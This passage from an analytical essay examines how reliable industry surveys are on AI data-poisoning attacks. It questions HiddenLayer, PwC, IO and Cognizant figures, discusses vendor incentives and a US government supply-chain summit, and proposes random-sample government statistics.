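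If one in five companies wrongly reported an attack, some managers may have counted bad data, a failed attempt or false text in a retrieved document as one, and others may not have known whether one occurred. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organizations could not say whether they had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months. (HiddenLayer describes this as "over a third", but 31% is less than a third.) If a questionnaire offers only "yes" and "no", and a third of the people who don't know choose "yes", about 10% of all respondents will report an attack falsely without being dishonest. The first calculation assumes this rate.

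Some real victims could also wrongly answer no. HiddenLayer found that 53% of respondents had withheld a report of a breach because they feared a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. People who hide breaches from the public might admit them in an anonymous survey, which would make surveys more complete than incident databases, or they might hide them there too. The 53% covers breaches of every kind, so it does not show how many poisoning attacks companies have kept secret.

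If only 20% of real victims admitted an attack, some of the yes answers in IO's survey must have been false, because truthful ones could come from at most 20% of companies. Either there were many real attacks and some false reports, or few attacks and many false reports. Evidence from elsewhere favours the second explanation. It would have been more useful to ask managers who said yes which data the attacker changed and how they found out, as Grosse's participants described in 2022, than to rely on this arithmetic.

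### A day with twelve government officials

On July 9, 2025, three researchers from the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a US academic project, spent a day with 12 people from six US government agencies discussing the software supply chain, the outside components and tools that go into a program. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison et al., 2026) summarizes the discussion without naming the participants, and offers another check on the questionnaires.

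The participants had voted in advance to discuss software bills of materials (lists of the components in a program), compliance, malicious code changes, build infrastructure, workplace culture, and language models and security. Poisoning was not a separate topic, but the participants may still have thought it important, because the subject of the summit limited their choices and anyone worried about poisoning could have voted for the session on language models. The discussion produced no percentages or rankings, and the 12 participants, who cared enough about software security to spend a day on it, are not a representative sample of the US government.

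Their problems with ordinary software show why an executive might struggle to judge the risk of poisoning. Several agencies could not get a full list of components from their suppliers, who delivered partial lists or said that they used open-source software without specifying which. One participant had asked for the source code and generated the list from it. A buyer who wants to know whether a model learned from tampered data needs to know where the data came from, and a supplier who will not list its software components seems unlikely to disclose which web pages are in its training data.

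The participants also found it hard to tell an attack from a mistake. An attacker can sneak a flaw into a program by copying a well-known programming error from a public catalogue, then claim it was an accident. Wrong labels in training data pose the same difficulty, so a manager who finds a thousand of them must guess whether someone added them deliberately when answering a yes-or-no survey question.

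Some participants doubted their own field's assurances. When they discussed tools that determine whether attackers can reach a flaw in a program, they said there were two stories, "we are doing well" and "how much do you want to bet that we are doing well". The 52% of leaders who feel unprepared for poisoning expressed similar doubts, and nobody has tested whether the others are better prepared.

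### What the publishers sell

The officials complained that makers of security tools have an incentive to have them produce many alerts, including false ones, so that the tools seem valuable. A company that sells protection against a threat has a similar reason to publish high survey numbers about it.

The findings in HiddenLayer's press release closely match the company's products. Its platform has four modules, for finding the AI systems in an organization, checking models from outside, simulating attacks and monitoring models in use. The press release reports that 76% of organizations call staff use of unapproved AI systems a definite or probable problem, that public repositories contain malware, that some organizations cannot tell whether they had a breach, and that only 34% work with an outside partner to detect AI threats.

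PwC concludes from its survey that "managed services have become essential", meaning that companies should pay a firm to run part of their security. PwC sells such services, and the page ends with contact details for its cybersecurity partners. Cognizant argues that companies should improve security and modernize technology in one programme, and it earns money from both. IO's customers are companies that need to show they follow security standards, so IO benefits commercially from alarm about any new kind of attack.

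A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline than to make its figures false. For instance, Cognizant found that organizations with strong practices had fewer incidents than average, but emphasized that even the best of them had incident rates of 67% to 78%. A competitor selling basic security tools could have emphasized the lower rates instead.

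Publishing every answer limits the damage. Microsoft also had commercial interests in 2020, but Siva Kumar and colleagues published how often each of the eleven attacks was picked, so readers could regroup them. PwC's previous report listed all twelve general threats with their percentages, the question's wording and the number of respondents. If PwC had published the same information for the 2027 question on AI-enabled attacks, readers would not have to work out the list's minimum length from four percentages.

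### What these surveys do well

The recent surveys have advantages over the academic studies. PwC's sample is 28 times as large as that of the 2022 questionnaire, and it includes regions that contributed little to the earlier studies, such as Latin America (12%) and Africa (5%). It is also large enough to show differences between roles that a survey of 28 organizations could not detect. For example, quantum computers, which could one day break common forms of encryption, rank seventh among the threats that organizations feel least prepared for, but chief information security officers rank them fourth.

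PwC also repeats its survey every year and is now in its 29th, so it can show changes over time when the question stays the same. In the previous edition, 78% of security and finance leaders expected their cybersecurity budget to grow, and in the 2027 edition 84% did. About 2,000 people answered each time, so the six-point rise is too large to be chance, provided that PwC recruited similar people for both editions. PwC could track data poisoning the same way if it kept the list and the wording fixed for a few years.

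PwC reports in the 2027 edition that 5% of organizations have fully implemented all seven of its data protection measures, down from 7% a year earlier, and concludes that the gap has widened. However, the previous edition gave the figure as 6%. With samples of about 2,400, chance could easily produce a one-point fall but would be unlikely to produce a two-point fall.

These surveys matter mainly because their respondents, executives and heads of security, decide what a company spends, although practitioners know more about models. In the 2027 survey, 58% of security leaders ranked AI among their top budget priorities, and 46% of respondents said that protection against AI-enabled attacks was influencing their spending for the coming year. If these people feel unprepared for data poisoning, their companies may buy defences against it whether or not an attack is likely, so their answers are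 just as useful for predicting spending when they misjudge the risk.

Official statistics could fill part of the gap, because governments can afford to survey companies chosen at random. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* does so and covers phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks and several other kinds of incident. Its 2025 edition had no category for poisoning, and no government survey appears to count such attacks. A random sample would show how common AI systems with exposed training data are among ordinary businesses, though it would not by itself prevent false reports, since a company chosen at random can misunderstand "poisoning" as easily as one from a panel.
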